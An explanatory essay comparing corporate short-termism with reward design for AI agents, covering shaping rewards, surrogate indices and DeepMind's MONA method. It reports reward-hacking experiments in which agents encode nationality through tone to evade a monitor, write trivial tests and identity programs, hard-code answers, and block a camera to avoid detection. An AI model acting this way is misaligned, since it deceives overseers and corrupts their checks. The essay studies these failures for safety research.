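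Giving an agent's reward a separate entry for the condition of the machines is the equivalent of making companies disclose their maintenance spending. Suppose an inspector values the parts after every step, and the agent's reward includes any change in that value. The table shows the reward for skipping the upkeep when γ is 1. The reward for paying for it is −$1.0 million in every case.

| What the reward counts | When the agent skips | At step 100 | Total over 150 steps | Total over 60 steps |
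|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 0 | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million | 0 |
| Cash and the change in the parts' value | −$1.5 million | 0 | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |

With the inspector, the loss appears as soon as the agent skips the upkeep. When the part breaks, the company pays $1.5 million to repair the damage, but the parts regain $1.5 million in value, so the two cancel out.

Researchers call this kind of reward potential-based shaping. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that it can provide rewards along the way without changing which actions lead to the best final outcome. This holds only if the closing valuation is the same whatever the agent did, for example because the developer refunds all deductions at the end. With a refund, the agent in the 60-step episode would skip the upkeep again. Keeping the deduction fixes the neglect only if the deduction is large enough.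 An inspector who notices less than two-thirds of the damage would deduct less than $1.0 million, and the agent would still skip the upkeep.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* also warns that a score based only on the latest record can miss earlier evidence. An inspector who sees today's vibration reading, but not the weeks of rising readings before it, might pass a failing pump. Measuring upkeep doesn't entirely remove the wait for results, because someone has to see parts fail to learn what a worn part costs.

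The remedy can also move the neglect elsewhere. If Stein is right that managers first cut what investors can't see, managers at a company that published its maintenance budget might cut staff training instead. The subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI training, that fixes for a single bias "redirect optimization pressure". *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how combining several scores can itself encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer wouldn't want.

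### Judges who inspect the work

Edmans and colleagues found that chief executives whose shares were vesting cut investment mainly at companies where institutions owned little of the stock. Large, informed owners can examine what produced the latest earnings. Their counterpart in training is a judge who examines how the agent reached its result. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a strict version of this for reasoning problems, in which a correct answer earns a reward only if every step of the reasoning is also correct.

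Inspection takes time. If an agent makes 64 attempts at a task, with up to 200 turns in each, a judge might have to read 12,800 turns before the model is adjusted once. Developers therefore tend to use other models as judges, and an agent can learn to satisfy the judge while getting its results in some other way.

*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), demonstrates this failure with a simulated loan officer. The agent, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

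After ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the penalty, yet it made better decisions than it could have from cash flow alone. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's accuracy collapsed.

In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the result was much the same. They suspect that earlier training had already made the model reluctant to mention it. So an agent that passes inspection may still be hiding something, even if nobody ever punished it for being open.

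### Predicting long-run results from early signals

A developer who can't wait for a later outcome can try to predict it. Economists who study job training have the same problem, because its effect on careers takes years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction of the long-run outcome. They take the early results from an experiment, and the link between those results and the final outcome from older records that contain both.

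Suppose a school system runs an experiment with smaller classes to learn how they affect graduation. Maths scores rise by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with 0.25. The index predicts that smaller classes raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points.

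The method rests on three assumptions:

- The experiment compares like with like, as it does when researchers assign people at random.
- The treatment affects the final outcome only through the early results, which is called surrogacy.
- Early results predict the final outcome equally well in the experiment and in the older records, which is called comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program in four parts of California. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and predicted them using records from the other three places. Six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and benefits gave estimates close to the actual effect over nine years. The standard error for the employment effect was 35 percent smaller than if they had waited for the long-run results, because the index leaves out later chance events unrelated to the program.

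They acknowledge that surrogacy can be doubted in any single case. For instance, smaller classes might raise earnings through skills that tests don't measure. They suggest building a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results.

Technology companies use similar methods. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), they often judge an experiment by a single metric built from early signals, and the simplest kind multiplies a short-run effect by a conversion factor. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But a policy chosen to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

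Predictions can also go wrong without anyone gaming them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unmeasured factors that affect both early and late results can make an index overstate long-run benefits. A change to a website might even increase use at first but drive customers away later, an outcome statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

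Stein's argument implies a further problem, which arises only when the index is used as a reward. The people who ran the Californian program couldn't aim at an index that economists built years later, but an agent trained on an index learns whatever raises it. Suppose older records show that each extra dollar of a plant's profit in the first half-year goes with two extra dollars over the next two years, because well-run plants earn more in both periods. An agent that skips the upkeep raises early profit by $1.0 million, so the index predicts a further $2.0 million, but the plant actually loses $1.5 million. Surrogacy fails because the worn part affects later profit in a way that early profit doesn't show.

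Updating the index with data from agent-run plants might not help. If every agent skips the same upkeep, the new index predicts lower profits for all of them, but an extra dollar of early profit still raises the prediction by about two dollars. Each agent is then in the same position as Stein's managers, whose investors already expect inflated earnings.

An index is therefore safer for checking a finished agent than for training one. But a developer who tests hundreds of agents and keeps the one with the highest index still selects for inflated signals.

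### Training on one step at a time

Delayed rewards and predicted outcomes both encourage an agent to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), is meant to remove that incentive from training and let people supply the foresight instead. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through a plan of two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. The plant agent might disconnect a sensor in January so that nobody notices the worn part in March.

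Ordinary training strengthens an action according to its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA uses only

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what actually happens. Later rewards don't count, which is the same as setting γ to 0. The agent can still be rewarded for upkeep. It costs $1.0 million now, but an overseer who understands the machine expects it to save $1.36 million in today's money, so the agent scores $0.36 million for doing it and nothing for skipping it. Disconnecting the sensor earns nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

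In the loan experiment, the MONA agent received the same rewards as the ordinary agent. The only difference was that the reward for the final decision didn't flow back to the summary. The MONA agent reached about 70 percent accuracy, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

In a second experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a small program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and another for passing them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but much lower on tests the researchers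 held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gap may not carry over to normal coding agents.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed one box in, as intended. Even an agent that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so under MONA.

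### What MONA gives up

MONA agents usually score lower on the measured reward, because they aren't trying to maximize its total. Some of the gap is a real loss of performance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely, if ever, learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose risks from reward hacking they judged to be limited. They see it as preparation for much more capable agents.

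MONA also does nothing about cheating in a single step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and a separate penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge on the Alignment Forum that the method offers no guarantee against longer schemes either, since every step of a harmful plan might look like the best choice at the time. One reader asked whether the agent would learn to impress its judges without doing anything useful. A co-author of the paper replied that an overseer who mistakenly approved a click on a restaurant's menu would next approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

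The approval must not depend on the outcomes of the agent's actions. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by giving it to a second, unchanging copy of the model and measuring how good the copy's decision was. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues expect a prediction market to have a similar weakness. Traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and bet on a good result, and the overseer would then reward the agent for a trick the overseer hadn't seen. A share price has the same weakness as a guide for managers, because investors bid for expected profit regardless of how a company makes it.

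This rule conflicts with the corporate remedies, which base rewards on more of the real outcome. A developer who scores an agent on results a month later gets better information about upkeep but also rewards any month-long scheme that worked.

The people or models that give approval are the weakest part of the method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, checked the original team's published data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. But that MONA agent had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with a learned judge, the best agent still never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time.

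Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, and may show only that training with a weak judge produces a weak agent.

### Short horizons in companies and in training

Some economists think boards can't tell good long projects from bad ones, so they deliberately keep managers on short horizons. MONA involves a similar tradeoff, since avoiding bad plans that overseers can't detect means giving up good plans they can't understand. In the earlier example of ten projects, the board did better to forbid them all if more than 37.5 percent were bad. A developer faces the same calculation without knowing what percentage of an AI's plans are bad.

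A company that relies on earnings pressure takes away managers' foresight without replacing it, so sound research suffers along with pet projects. MONA replaces the agent's foresight with its overseer's. The nearest corporate equivalent would be a head office that rewarded a manager for each decision according to its own forecast of the benefits and never looked at the results. The manager would have good reason to make proposals sound better than they were, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has the same incentive to influence its overseer.

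MONA doesn't prevent neglect that the overseer can't see. If the worn part is hidden, the agent scores −$1.0 million for the upkeep and zero for skipping it, so it skips the upkeep, as Stein's manager does. An agent trained over 150 steps would at least encounter the breakdown. Longer horizons therefore help with costs that arrive late, while shorter ones help against schemes that take time to carry out.

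A developer can combine the two by counting real rewards for a limited number of steps and adding the overseer's approval at the end, like the inspector who values the plant on the last day. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. In versions of the grid where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started cheating only at longer horizons. The horizon has to be shorter than the quickest harmful scheme, and nobody knows how long such a scheme would take outside a toy grid.
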